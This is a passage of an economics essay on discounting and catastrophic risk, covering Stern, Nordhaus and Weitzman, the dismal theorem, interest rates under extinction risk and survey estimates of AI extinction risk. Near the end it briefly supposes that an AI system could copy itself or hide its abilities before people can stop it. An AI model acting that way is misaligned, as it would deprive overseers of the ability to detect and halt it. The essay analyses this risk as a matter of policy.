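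The standard growth model includes both effects. Let capital receive a share a of national income and wear out at the rate d. On a steady path with a constant population, investment has to replace worn-out capital and expand the stock at the rate g, so it equals (g + d) times the capital stock. The net return on capital is r, which makes the capital stock equal to a/(r + d) years of output. The share of output saved is therefore

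s = a(g + d)/(r + d)

The table compares the two formulas. The first column of results assumes a 5% return. The second takes r from the Ramsey formula, assumes that a is 30%, d is 5% and g is 2%, and gives saving before subtracting depreciation.

| Values | δ | η | Saving in Weitzman's formula | Saving with technical progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's | 0.1% | 1 | 98% | 30% |
| Nordhaus, simplified | 3% | 1 | 40% | 21% |
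| Weitzman's "trio of twos" | 2% | 2 | 30% | 19% |
| Stern's δ, higher η | 0.1% | 2.25 | 44% | 22% |

The world actually saves roughly a quarter of its output, which is between Stern's figure and the others. Saving in this model cannot exceed capital's share of income as long as r is above g, so the model no longer produces a saving rate near 100%.

The remaining effect is about as large as Nordhaus found. If people immediately raised their saving from 21% to 30%, they would cut their consumption by 11%. The larger capital stock would eventually raise their successors' consumption by about 3%. This sacrifice is a lot to ask for the benefit of much richer people, and many would refuse. With η at 2.25, people would be asked to save little more than they do now. The saving objection, like the wrinkle, therefore applies mainly to Stern's combination of δ and η. Weitzman allowed for this when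 he said that a planner with a small δ needs a relatively large η.

A defender of Stern's values could also accept the 30% savings rate and argue that people save too little, since the fact that they save less does not prove they are right to. But the defender would then have to support more investment in general, including in schools and research, and could not apply the low discount rate only to the climate.

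Nordhaus anticipated attempts to use a low discount rate for climate policy and ordinary rates for everything else. He thought this was a roundabout way to prevent dangerous warming, and said a government with that aim should limit warming directly, which would be cheaper and more transparent. By the same reasoning, an agency that lowers its discount rate until AI safety projects pass a cost-benefit test would do better to state the probability of catastrophe it is willing to tolerate.

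### What market returns can and cannot show

An interest rate balances the wishes of borrowers and lenders who are alive now. If a 40-year-old wants a 3% return before she will put off a purchase until retirement, we learn how she trades pleasures within her own life, but not what she thinks she owes to people in 2200, who cannot take part in today's markets. Market prices also give more weight to the preferences of wealthier people. Although Weitzman criticised Stern, he conceded that market behaviour might be a poor guide to the weight people should give their great-grandchildren.

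A descriptive analyst also has to choose among market rates. Weitzman put the average real return at about 1% on Treasury bills and 7% on shares. At 1%, £100 due in a century is worth £36.79 today, and at 7% it is worth 9p. The first value is about 400 times the second, a ratio four times as large as the one between values discounted at Stern's rate and at Weitzman's 6%.

In finance theory, the choice depends on whether a project's benefits rise and fall with the economy. If they do, investors will want the higher return. If the project pays the same in good times and bad, it works more like insurance, and the safe rate is appropriate. Most climate models, including the one Stern's team used, treat damage as a percentage of output, which points to the higher return. Weitzman thought harm to farmland, coasts and wildlife would follow the economy less closely. He calculated that an even mixture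 of the two cases would bring the rate down to 1.7% over a 100-year horizon.

It is unclear which market return should be used to discount the benefits of AI safety. The danger may be greatest in the futures where AI also makes the economy grow fastest, which suggests using the higher return. But protection against a disaster that would leave survivors destitute is closer to insurance, which suggests using the lower one.

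Weitzman then tried to do what a strict descriptive approach requires, and chose δ and η to fit both returns at once. When growth varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of σ, the textbook formulas are

safe return = δ + ηg − ½η²σ²

return on shares − safe return = ησ²

The last term in the first formula reflects the extra saving people do when they are unsure about the future. With δ, g and σ all at 2% and η at 2, the formulas predict a safe return of 5.9% and a gap of only 0.1 points. The observed gap is about 6 points, and matching it with σ at 2% requires an η of 0.06/0.0004, or 150. A safe return of 1% then requires a δ of 151% a year.

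Nobody has preferences like these. At η = 150, a person who became 1% richer would value an extra pound less than a quarter as much as before. At δ = 151%, welfare next year would count only 22% as much as welfare this year. Weitzman concluded that choosing δ and η to match observed behaviour was a "fantasy".

Economists call the two mismatches the risk-free rate puzzle and the equity premium puzzle, and they have not agreed on a solution. Investors may fear rare disasters missing from the historical record, and accept a low return on safe assets because those assets would still pay out in a disaster. If so, a low safe rate would reflect this fear more than investors' patience.

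A descriptive economist can fall back on reading r off the market and using it to discount money, without estimating δ and η separately. That is sensible for a flood barrier that will protect property for 30 years. It helps much less with extinction, because the analyst then needs to know how much of r is δ and how much reflects the expectation that people will be richer, and market data do not separate the two.

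### Favouring one's own generation

Arrow later defended a position between the two camps. In *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999), he accepted that treating all generations alike was a reasonable ethical requirement, but he was just as sure that morality could not demand very high saving from any one generation. He reconciled the two by allowing people to give extra weight to themselves and those close to them. Philosophers call this agent-relative concern, because what a person should do depends partly on who that person is. For example, a mother may feed her own child first without believing that other children matter less.

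A constant δ is a poor model of this attitude. Someone might give full weight to people alive today, half weight to the next generation and a fifth to everyone later. They would give people born in 2300 and people born in 2800 the same weight, because both groups seem equally distant from us. But a δ of 3% makes the later group count for less than a millionth as much as the earlier one.

The difference is large when the loss is permanent. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years at its present size, a flat weight of one-fifth makes that future worth 2,000 years of present welfare. With a δ of 3%, it is worth about 33 years. So concern for one's own generation can justify a moderate reduction in the value of preventing extinction, but not the enormous reduction a conventional rate produces.

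Agent-relative concern also creates a planning problem, which explains the "gaming" in Arrow's title. People today may want the generation of 2100 to save generously for the generation of 2200, but the people of 2100 will favour themselves too. Any plan that needs a century of cooperation is therefore much more vulnerable to this problem than a measure that prevents a catastrophe within the next decade.

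Cowen and Parfit accepted that people may favour their own, but not when they inflict serious harm. They argued that a government choosing where to test nuclear weapons may not give deaths from fallout less weight because the victims are foreigners. A company that builds an AI system which might kill everyone is in much the same position, and it can't give outsiders' deaths less weight on the grounds that it may favour its own. A government that funds research to guard against another country's AI is offering help, so it may have more freedom to put its own citizens first.

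### When investors expect extinction

AI changes little about δ under the prescriptive approach. The argument for equal concern is the same whether the danger comes from greenhouse gases or software, and an economist who accepts it will keep δ near zero whatever happens to interest rates. The descriptive approach faces a new difficulty, because the danger being assessed can itself change the market rate.

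Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, worked out how real interest rates should respond to the prospect of AI either raising world economic growth above 30% a year or wiping out humanity. Expecting either outcome should push rates up, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon, and borrowers have to offer higher rates when fewer people want to lend.

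The extinction effect follows from an ordinary saving decision. Someone who lends £1 for a year gets back £(1 + r), but can enjoy it only if she survives. If humanity has a yearly probability h of ending, the payoff is worth 1 − h times as much to her as it would be without the danger. She will lend only if the interest makes up the difference. For small risks, the Ramsey formula becomes

r = δ + h + ηg

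In every class of model that Chow and colleagues examined, each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds about one point to the interest rate, provided that someone in the market foresees the danger. The effect of growth is less dependable. If AI brings a stream of new goods that people badly want, extra money might stay valuable no matter how rich they become, and the prospect of growth might not raise rates at all.

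Fear of a disaster that leaves survivors can have the opposite effect. Safe bonds would still pay out, and unlike after an extinction, there would be people left to collect the money, who would need it badly. People who fear such a disaster may therefore buy more bonds and drive interest rates down.

Suppose the real interest rate rises from 3% to 5% because investors come to believe that AI brings a 2% annual risk of extinction. A descriptive analyst who holds η and g fixed will conclude that δ has risen by two points, mistaking the extinction risk for impatience. If she then uses 5% to value a programme that would remove the risk, she will wrongly include that risk when she discounts the programme's benefits.

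The table shows how large this error can be. In its example, people will receive a benefit of £100 in 50 years if humanity survives. A programme would reduce h to zero for the whole period, raising the probability of receiving the benefit from e^(−50h) to 1. The last two columns give the present value of that increase, first at the 3% rate that would apply without the danger and then at the market rate.

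| Yearly extinction risk | Market rate | Value of the programme at 3% | Value at the market rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | £8.78 | £5.33 |
| 2% | 5% | £14.10 | £5.19 |
| 4% | 7% | £19.29 | £2.61 |
| 8% | 11% | £21.90 | £0.40 |

At a constant discount rate of 3%, the programme is worth more when it removes a greater danger, as it should be. At the market rate, its value falls once the danger exceeds about 1.4% a year, and is close to zero when investors are most afraid. Nordhaus did not face this problem, because few investors expected climate change to end humanity.

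The remedy is to subtract h from the market rate before using it, but the rate alone does not show how much of it is h. In an example from Chow and colleagues, δ is 1% and η is 1, so raising growth from 1% to 30% a year raises the real interest rate from 2% to 31%. At that rate, £100 due in ten years is worth only £4.50 today. The steep discount makes sense for money, because its recipients would be about 20 times richer. If the same 31% came from extinction risk, it would give no reason to care less about what happens to people in ten years' time.

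### Have bond markets priced in advanced AI?

Chow and colleagues wanted to use interest rates to forecast AI. To test whether rates respond to expected growth, they used inflation-linked bonds, whose yields are close to real interest rates, and long-term forecasts covering 89 countries. Real rates tended to be higher where forecasters expected faster growth, and they rose when those expectations rose.

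In the online post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. They argued that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

The rate has since risen considerably. In August 2026 it was around 3%, close to its highest in 18 years, Robertson (2026) reported for Reuters in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*. The 10-year real rate reached 2.92% on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

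If the whole rise in the 30-year rate reflected fear of extinction, investors would be expecting a risk of about 1.4% a year, or one in three over 30 years. Robertson cited a more ordinary explanation, a surge in borrowing. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, and the US government was running a deficit of about 6% of GDP. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) also reported that data-centre investment was pushing rates up, but found that weaker housing investment was offsetting this for the time being.

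Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blamed government deficits for the rise in long-term yields. Yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November, which is hard to explain if AI had been driving yields up. Competition for future wealth may also affect interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumed that richer households would control more of the AI systems that replace human workers, and found that this alone could raise interest rates substantially before such systems arrive.

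*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied shorter periods and found that yields moved in the other direction. It examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major AI models. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

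In the simplest version of the theory, each release would have lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome means extinction or such abundance that money loses its use. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to a fall of almost three points. It is hard to believe that investors started with a probability that high in 2022, when the 30-year real rate was below 2%.

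Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether changing fears of extinction alone could explain the changes in yields. An ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that mature on the same day would both become worthless if everyone died, so a change in that risk alone should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. The ratio moved for longer maturities, so something else was affecting yields. For instance, AI might enrich people who save a lot, or make US government debt safer by raising future tax revenue.

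Most of the models in that sample were closed, meaning their developers kept the trained parameters private. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added models that anyone could download and modify, and found that long-term yields moved in opposite directions after the two kinds of release. The total effect of AI news on yields may therefore be smaller than the effect measured from closed releases alone.

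The asset-return puzzles make the level of interest rates especially hard to interpret. With Weitzman's values, the standard formula predicts a safe return almost five percentage points above the one he observed. An error that large could hide a considerable extinction risk, or make a negligible one look important. Changes in rates are better evidence than levels, but many other things change at the same time.

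Traders may also have little reason to bet on extinction, because someone who correctly foresees it can profit only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money. A low interest rate is therefore weaker evidence against extinction than against rapid growth, since a trader who correctly predicts a boom will live to spend the profit. Even the growth signal was still hard to find in March 2026, when one of the paper's authors discussed in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) why Silicon Valley's expectations were not showing up in interest rates.

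Analysts valuing AI catastrophe can still use market returns to judge what else the money could achieve. But they have to rely on ethical argument to decide how much weight to give future people, and on forecasts of the risk to estimate the probability of extinction.

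## Can the worst outcomes matter more than the discount rate?

The models behind the Stern–Nordhaus dispute gave catastrophe only a small role, and Weitzman thought this could matter more than the discount rate. His 2007 review of Stern's work proposed treating climate policy mainly as insurance, while most economists had treated it as a kind of saving, in which people consume less now so that later generations can have more. Someone who buys insurance gives up money in the likely case that nothing goes wrong to have more in the unlikely case that something does.

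Fire insurance can be worth buying even though the premium is higher than the homeowner's average loss, because a pound would do her far more good after a fire had destroyed most of what she owned. By the same logic, a high η makes the planner spend more on preventing ruin, even though it makes the planner spend less on descendants who will be richer.

Weitzman took an average forecast of 2.8°C of further warming over a century from the IPCC's 2007 report, with about a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C and about a 3% chance of exceeding 6°C. Air conditioning and sea walls could make up for much of the harm from mild warming, but not for mass extinctions. He suspected that Stern's urgency really came from fear of such disasters, and that the low δ and η were an indirect way of including that fear in the calculation. He wanted economists to argue openly for insurance against these outcomes.

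The usual models were poorly suited to weighing the worst outcomes. In the 2008 version of DICE, 10°C of warming reduces world output by 19%. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calculated that if the economy grew by 2% a year, this loss would leave output in two centuries at 44 times today's level instead of 55 times. That is equivalent to growth slowing from 2% to 1.9%. Yet according to a study he cited, warming of 11 or 12°C would leave more than half of today's population living in places where, at least once a year, the heat could kill a person in about six hours. Weitzman acknowledged that Nordhaus had never meant his damage estimates to cover such temperatures. But a modeller who used them at those temperatures would find that catastrophe hardly mattered at any discount rate.

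### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gave the insurance argument a mathematical basis, which he called the dismal theorem. It concerns fat-tailed probability distributions, in which the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome becomes more extreme. He asked how much present consumption people would give up for one extra guaranteed unit in the future. Under fairly general conditions, the amount has no upper limit, merely because people have to estimate how widely outcomes vary.

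The argument runs as follows.

1. Set present consumption at 1 and write future consumption as e^(−x), so that x measures how far it falls. An extra unit in the future then has a marginal utility of e^(ηx), which rises exponentially as the fall gets deeper.
2. Suppose x follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a known spread s. Deep falls become unlikely so quickly that average marginal utility is finite. If consumption grows by 2% on average, s is 2% and η is 2, the average is 0.96.
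3. Now suppose nobody knows s. People have to infer it from n past observations and from what they believed beforehand. Weitzman gave this prior knowledge a strength, k, and a higher k makes a very wide spread less credible.
4. Each possible s gives a different bell curve, and a forecaster has to average all of them. The result is a Student-t distribution. It looks much like a normal distribution in the middle, but far out in the tail the probability falls only as a power of x, roughly as 1/x^(n+k).
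5. Multiply the two. A fall of size x contributes about e^(ηx)/x^(n+k) to average marginal utility. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average is infinite.

More evidence raises n, but the average stays infinite for any finite n. Time preference doesn't change this, because it only multiplies the average by a discount factor, and any fixed fraction of infinity is infinite. Weitzman extended the result from the bell curve to almost any distribution whose scale people have to estimate.

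The average is infinite because marginal utility eventually rises faster than the probability term falls. If η is 2 and n + k is 10, the probability term falls about a thousandfold when x doubles from 1 to 2, and again when x doubles from 5 to 10. Marginal utility rises only sevenfold in the first doubling, so the deeper fall in consumption adds less to the average, but it rises 22,000-fold in the second. The contributions start to grow at x = 5, where consumption is 0.7% of today's level. If n + k is 100, they start to grow only at x = 50, where the whole world's yearly consumption would be worth far less than a penny.

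The infinity in Weitzman's result comes from levels of consumption too low for anyone to survive, so he needed some way to exclude them from the calculation.

### Putting a limit on the loss

Weitzman assumed a minimum level of consumption below which people die, and tied it to the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL is the money people will give up for small cuts in their risk of death, expressed per death avoided. He put it at roughly 100 times yearly consumption per person. His parameter λ is a similar rate for a whole society giving up consumption to reduce the risk of its own end. He thought λ should be much higher than the VSL, and tried 1,000.

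When η is 2, the minimum equals 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption, or about 1% if λ is 100 and 0.1% if λ is 1,000. The dismal theorem is that the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ does.

As an illustration, Weitzman considered a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that would end all life. With η = 2 and λ = 1,000, his utility function implies that people would give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it.

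1. Let utility be 1 + λ − 1/C for people who are alive and consume C, and zero for the dead. At today's consumption of 1, utility is λ.
2. If people face a probability q of death, their expected utility is (1 − q)λ.
3. If they pay a share w of their consumption to remove the risk, their utility is 1 + λ − 1/(1 − w).
4. The most they will pay makes the two equal, which gives w = qλ/(1 + qλ).

In Weitzman's example, qλ is 5, so w is 5/6, or 83%. A more ordinary λ also gives a high w. A value of a statistical life of $10 million is about 180 times a yearly consumption of $55,000, and some models of AI safety spending start from similar values. If λ is 180 and the probability q is 1%, then qλ is 1.8 and w is 1.8/2.8, or 64%.

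| Probability of catastrophe | λ = 100 | λ = 180 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 15% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 47% | 83% |
| 1% | 50% | 64% | 91% |
| 10% | 91% | 95% | 99% |

These percentages are less extreme than they look. Because λ compares the value of survival with one year's consumption, w is a share of a single year's consumption, paid once. If people could spread the payment over ten years, λ would be 18 instead of 180, and they would give up about 15% a year for a decade. The percentages also assume that the payment eliminates the risk. If it only reduced the probability from 1% to 0.98%, people would pay about 3.5% of one year's consumption.

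The example also leaves out any delay before the catastrophe. Suppose it is 200 years away, roughly Weitzman's horizon for climate change, and consumption stays constant until then. Discounting then multiplies qλ by e^(−200δ). At Stern's δ of 0.1%, people would still give up 80% of a year's consumption. At 3% they would give up 1.2%, and λ would have to be about 400,000 to bring the figure back to 83%.

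Weitzman was aware of this conflict. The expected loss grows without limit as λ rises and shrinks towards zero as the delay lengthens, and nobody knows λ well enough to say which effect is stronger. Delay is a serious problem for his argument about the climate, because the oceans absorb heat for centuries. Stand-Up Economist's *Climate change fat tails*, which summarises a paper written with Gerard Roe, adds that the highest estimated levels of eventual warming would take especially long to reach. The worst outcomes are much more likely to outweigh the discount rate when they could happen within a few decades.

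### The critics

Nordhaus first replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He granted that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distribution, but thought the theorem's conditions were too restrictive to cover many kinds of uncertainty. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he set out those conditions more simply. He showed that the theorem requires a fat tail and also requires that marginal utility rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, faster than the probability falls.

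In Nordhaus's version, the probability of very low consumption shrinks as a power of consumption, and a larger exponent means a thinner tail. Average marginal utility is infinite only if η is at least the exponent plus one. To estimate the exponent, Nordhaus collected declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Wars and swings in commodity prices had caused many of the worst declines. The exponent was about 4.2 for all declines above a threshold of roughly 15%, but only about 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. Taking 3 as a compromise, he concluded that the theorem would need an η of at least 4, which he considered too high.

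This evidence is weaker than it looks. With the estimate for the largest disasters, an η of about 3.4 would be enough, which is within Dasgupta's proposed range of 2 to 4. Every country in the data also had survivors, and most had neighbours that could trade with them or send aid, so a collapse of the whole world economy might follow a different pattern.

Nordhaus also argued that Antarctic ice cores made it safe to rule out more than about 12°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide. If so, a central quantity in Weitzman's example has an upper limit. Weitzman had already considered such a limit and thought it would settle little, because economists knew so little about the damage from warming that would still be possible, such as 10°C.

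Another objection was that unbounded utility leads to absurd decisions. Suppose an asteroid might hit the Earth and $10 trillion would deflect it. A society with unbounded utility would pay even if the probability of impact were 10 to the power of minus one million. The same reasoning would apply to every other threat that could conceivably reduce consumption to zero, and the society can't spend nearly all its income on each of them. Nordhaus's examples of possible tail events ranged from earthquakes and financial meltdowns to "robotic enslavement".

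Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, also rejected infinite marginal utility. He noted that although zero consumption usually means death, people place a finite value on their lives. In his example, T degrees of warming reduce consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its former level, so with η = 2, marginal utility is (1 + T)². He compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of at least 10°C is 0.7% under the thin-tailed distribution and 4.1% under the fat-tailed one. Average marginal utility is 13 under the first and infinite under the second.

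Pindyck's remedy was to stop marginal utility from rising above some chosen temperature. The table works out his example for three such limits.

| Marginal utility stops rising at | Consumption lost by then | Average, thin tail | Average, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 83% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 95% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| No limit | – | 13.0 | infinite |

Any limit makes the fat-tailed average finite, and with a low limit the thin tail even gives a stronger reason to act than the fat one, as Pindyck had pointed out. But nobody can observe where the limit lies, and moving it from 5°C to 20°C multiplies the fat-tailed average by 2.6 while raising the thin-tailed one by only a quarter.

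Weitzman later defended himself by calling infinity "a side show" and arguing that the real problem was that the answer depends on obscure choices about how to cut off the tail. This weaker claim survives the criticism, but it is much less useful to a government, which cannot work out a budget from it. Weitzman accepted this limitation and, in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), advised economists to present their best estimates, try many assumptions about extremes, and admit how little the results could settle.

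According to Antony Millner of the Grantham Research Institute, results from social choice theory can imply that society values a catastrophe as infinitely bad even when every individual's utility is bounded. He also thought the usual welfare measures were badly suited to catastrophes that change the size of the population, and his alternative gave them less influence.

The theorem leaves out policies and learning, which bear more directly on what to do. Even an enormous expected loss does not justify spending if no spending would reduce it, as in Nordhaus's example of an asteroid too large to deflect. Nordhaus also expected people to learn more about the climate and change course if the news was bad. Weitzman doubted that they could do so in time, since about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after a century and about 20% after a thousand years.

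### Weitzman's test for catastrophes

Weitzman expected the objection that his theorem covers too much. His 2009 article listed about half a dozen "nightmare scenarios" besides climate change, including biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He agreed that each might deserve its own analysis but thought none was nearly as critical as climate change. He allowed that this judgment might be "little more than raw intuition".

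He did suggest asking how far existing knowledge limits the tail. That knowledge consists of prior knowledge (k), such as a general principle that makes disaster implausible, and inductive knowledge (n), which comes from experience. When both are low, people have little basis for ruling out the worst outcomes.

Weitzman applied the test to two other possible catastrophes. Some people feared that genes from modified crops would escape and devastate wild species. He thought prior knowledge made this unlikely. Countless mutations had already arisen over millions of years and only the fittest had survived, so a plant bred for human tastes should compete poorly in the wild. For asteroids he relied on inductive knowledge, since astronomers know something about their orbits and past collisions. He put the probability of a very large impact over two centuries at about a ten-thousandth of the probability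 of a climate cataclysm.

Nobody had ever observed a planet absorb so much greenhouse gas so quickly, so Weitzman estimated the chance of extreme warming by averaging 22 published studies and making a rough allowance for the gases that warming itself would release. He put the probability that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming at 5%, and the probability of more than 20°C at 1%. Nordhaus objected that this method exaggerates the chance of extreme warming, because several independent studies together should be more precise than any one of them. Weitzman answered that the studies used different models, and that even a 2% probability would disturb him.

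He did not apply the test to computers. We have less inductive knowledge about advanced AI than about the climate. Nobody has yet seen what happens when machines become far more capable than people in every field, so there are no past cases to count. Accidents with weaker systems show some of the ways people can lose control, but it's uncertain how much they reveal about stronger systems. Climate scientists at least have 800,000 years of ice-core records and models based on physics, while AI researchers have no comparable model that estimates the probability of extinction from computing power or training methods.

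Prior knowledge is a little more reassuring. AI systems depend on chips, electricity and people to maintain both, so humans have a way to stop them. This is a good reason to expect that people could contain many early failures, but it weakens as machines take over more of the maintenance, and it doesn't apply if the danger is a person using AI to make a virus. Weitzman's argument about crops also has no equivalent for AI, because evolution has not already tested minds much more capable than ours.

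Weitzman's test puts AI in the same group as climate change. But the test identifies dangers that people can't confidently rule out, and an imaginative person can invent any number of those. Weitzman's concern about the climate also rested on published estimates and a known physical mechanism. A similar case for AI needs some positive reason to think catastrophe is likely enough to matter.

### How likely do AI researchers think it is?

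Without a physical model, the most common approach is to ask researchers. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 also had medians of about 5% for extremely bad outcomes. AI has advanced so much since 2023 that even that year's survey is better treated as history than as a guide to what researchers think now.

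Other groups gave lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median among "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, was 0.38%.

These survey estimates are opinions, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to respond. Skill at building AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects on society, and an estimate that doubles when the question changes is not very precise.

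Even so, 5% is too high to count as a tail probability in the usual sense. Nordhaus had in mind events expected once in a thousand or a million years. A 5% risk is large enough that no special theorem is needed to show that it matters. Even without a fat tail, with λ at 180, people would give up 90% of a year's consumption to remove a 5% risk, and 41% to remove the superforecasters' 0.38% risk.

Much of the uncertainty about climate change is about how bad it could get, and the dismal theorem works by widening that range. Extinction caps the loss once someone has chosen λ, so the main unknown is the probability of extinction, q. Uncertainty about q does not fatten a tail, because expected utility depends only on the average value of q. Someone evenly divided between 0.1% and 9.9% should pay the same for complete safety as someone who is sure of 5%. The cap would fail only for outcomes worse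 than extinction, which might include the enslavement that Nordhaus mentioned.

High estimates still strongly influence the average. Weitzman compared this to hearing from two equally credible advisers, one who recommends full fire insurance and one who calls it unnecessary. He thought it would be wrong to choose between them by tossing a coin, because the two possible mistakes are so unequal. Suppose one adviser puts the risk from AI at 10% and another at one in 10,000, and a government gives the first only one chance in ten of being right. Its average is just over 1%, which is enough to produce the 64% in the earlier example. But anyone with a sufficiently frightening theory can raise the average in the same way, so a government has to ask how much evidence supports each adviser before assigning weights.

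### Dangers on both sides

Insurance is a good analogy for a measure that creates no large risk of its own. Some climate policies could create such risks, and Weitzman wanted analysts to compare the bad tail of each remedy with the bad tail of the problem. For instance, stored carbon dioxide might escape, and particles released into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might have unforeseen harmful side effects.

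Spending on AI safety research is fairly close to ordinary insurance, although it could make developers overconfident or help them build stronger systems sooner. Stopping AI altogether is a much larger intervention that could deprive people of medical advances and better defences against pandemics. If only the more careful developers obeyed, the less careful ones could take the lead. An effective worldwide ban might require so much surveillance and force that its enforcers could become impossible to remove. These dangers also score poorly on Weitzman's test, since nobody has ever tried to stop such a valuable technology worldwide.

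The dismal theorem doesn't help in choosing between stopping and continuing AI, because if each option carries an infinite expected loss, the difference between them is undefined. With a finite λ, the comparison depends on the probabilities. Suppose that stopping AI would remove a 5% risk of extinction but add two percentage points of risk from other causes, so that the total risk fell by three points. If the risk from AI were only 0.38%, stopping it would instead raise the total by about 1.6 points. If the risks of stopping and continuing would arrive at about the same time and be equally final, neither λ nor the discount rate affects which option is safer. They affect only how much consumption people should give up for the safer one.

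In 2007 Weitzman preferred a middle course for the climate. Governments would tighten emissions limits steadily, pay for research into early signs of disaster, and plan for the worst cases. After ten or twenty years they could still decide on drastic cuts if the evidence justified them. A similar plan for AI would allow development to continue under stricter safeguards while governments looked for warning signs and prepared the means to stop it.

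Such a plan works only if the warning comes early enough for people to act on it. With climate change, Weitzman worried about how long the damage would last once people noticed it. With AI, there might be very little time between the first clear warning and the catastrophe, particularly if a system could copy itself or hide its abilities. In that case, governments would have to build a way to stop it before they knew whether they would need one.

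## How did economists work with the disagreement afterwards?

Governments had to set climate policy while economists were still arguing about discount rates and catastrophic tails. Some economists therefore looked for defensible ways to decide without first proving one rate correct. They averaged the rival rates, adjusted them for risk, polled experts, or set a limit on warming and looked for the cheapest way to meet it. These methods would produce quite different kinds of estimate if applied to AI.

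### Averaging discount factors

Weitzman asked what to do if Stern and his critics are equally likely to be right. Halfway between 1.4% and 6% is 3.7%, but he thought it was a mistake to average the rates. A rate affects a decision only through the discount factor, so the analyst should average the factors and then find the single rate that would give the same result. If p_i is the probability that the rate r_i is correct, the equivalent rate for a benefit due in t years is

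r(t) = −(1/t) × ln(Σ p_i e^(−r_i t))

The table applies this to £100, with even odds on the two rates.

| Years until payment | Value at 1.4% | Value at 6% | Average value | Equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £86.94 | £54.88 | £70.91 | 3.4% |
| 50 | £49.66 | £4.98 | £27.32 | 2.6% |
| 100 | £24.66 | £0.25 | £12.45 | 2.1% |
| 200 | £6.08 | under 1p | £3.04 | 1.7% |
| 500 | £0.09 | under 1p | £0.05 | 1.5% |

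After 200 years the 6% rate contributes almost nothing, so the average is half the value at 1.4%. This halving happens only once, however long the wait, so it is equivalent to adding 0.35 percentage points a year to the 1.4% rate over 200 years, but only 0.14 points over 500 years. The equivalent rate therefore keeps falling towards the lowest rate in the mixture. The low rate strongly affects the result even when it is thought unlikely. With only a 10% chance that 1.4% is right, the equivalent rate over a century is 3.6%, although the average of the rates is 5.5%. Weitzman concluded that Stern's rate might be "more right than wrong" even if Stern's reasons for it were poor.

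For a permanent loss of life, the calculation should use a range of values for δ. A permanent stream of welfare is worth 1/δ years of present welfare, which is 1,000 years at Stern's 0.1% and 33 at 3%. If the two rates are equally likely, the average value is 517 years, whereas discounting at the average rate of 1.55% would give only 65. Even with a 10% chance that Stern's rate is right and a 90% chance that 3% is, the average value is 130 years. An estimate of the loss from an AI catastrophe made this way would be a single number, and most of it would come from the lowest δ that the analyst took seriously.

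This reasoning is sound when the uncertainty is about a fact. In *Discounting* (2024), Christian Gollier of the Toulouse School of Economics gives an example in which the ethical parameters are fixed, with δ at zero and η at 2, and only future growth is uncertain. Consumption has a 90% chance of growing at 2.33% a year and a 10% chance of shrinking at 1%. A guaranteed $1,000 in a century is worth $9 today if consumption grows and $7,389 if it shrinks. The weighted average is $747, which corresponds to a discount rate of 0.29%. Applying the Ramsey formula to the expected growth rate of 2% would instead give 4%.

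It is much less clear that the method works for ethical disagreement. Suppose δ is 0.1% under one view and 3% under another, and we give people alive today a weight of 1 under both. People living a century from now then have weights of 0.905 and 0.050, which average 0.48 if we give the two views even odds. But we could just as well give the later people a weight of 1 under both views. People alive today would then have weights of 1.105 and 20.1, or 10.6 on average, so someone living in a century would count for only 0.09 of someone living now. The answer changes fivefold depending on which group's weight we fix at 1, even though the views and their odds are the same. Gollier's example avoids this problem because it uses a single ethical view to value consumption in both futures, and today's sacrifice is the same in each.

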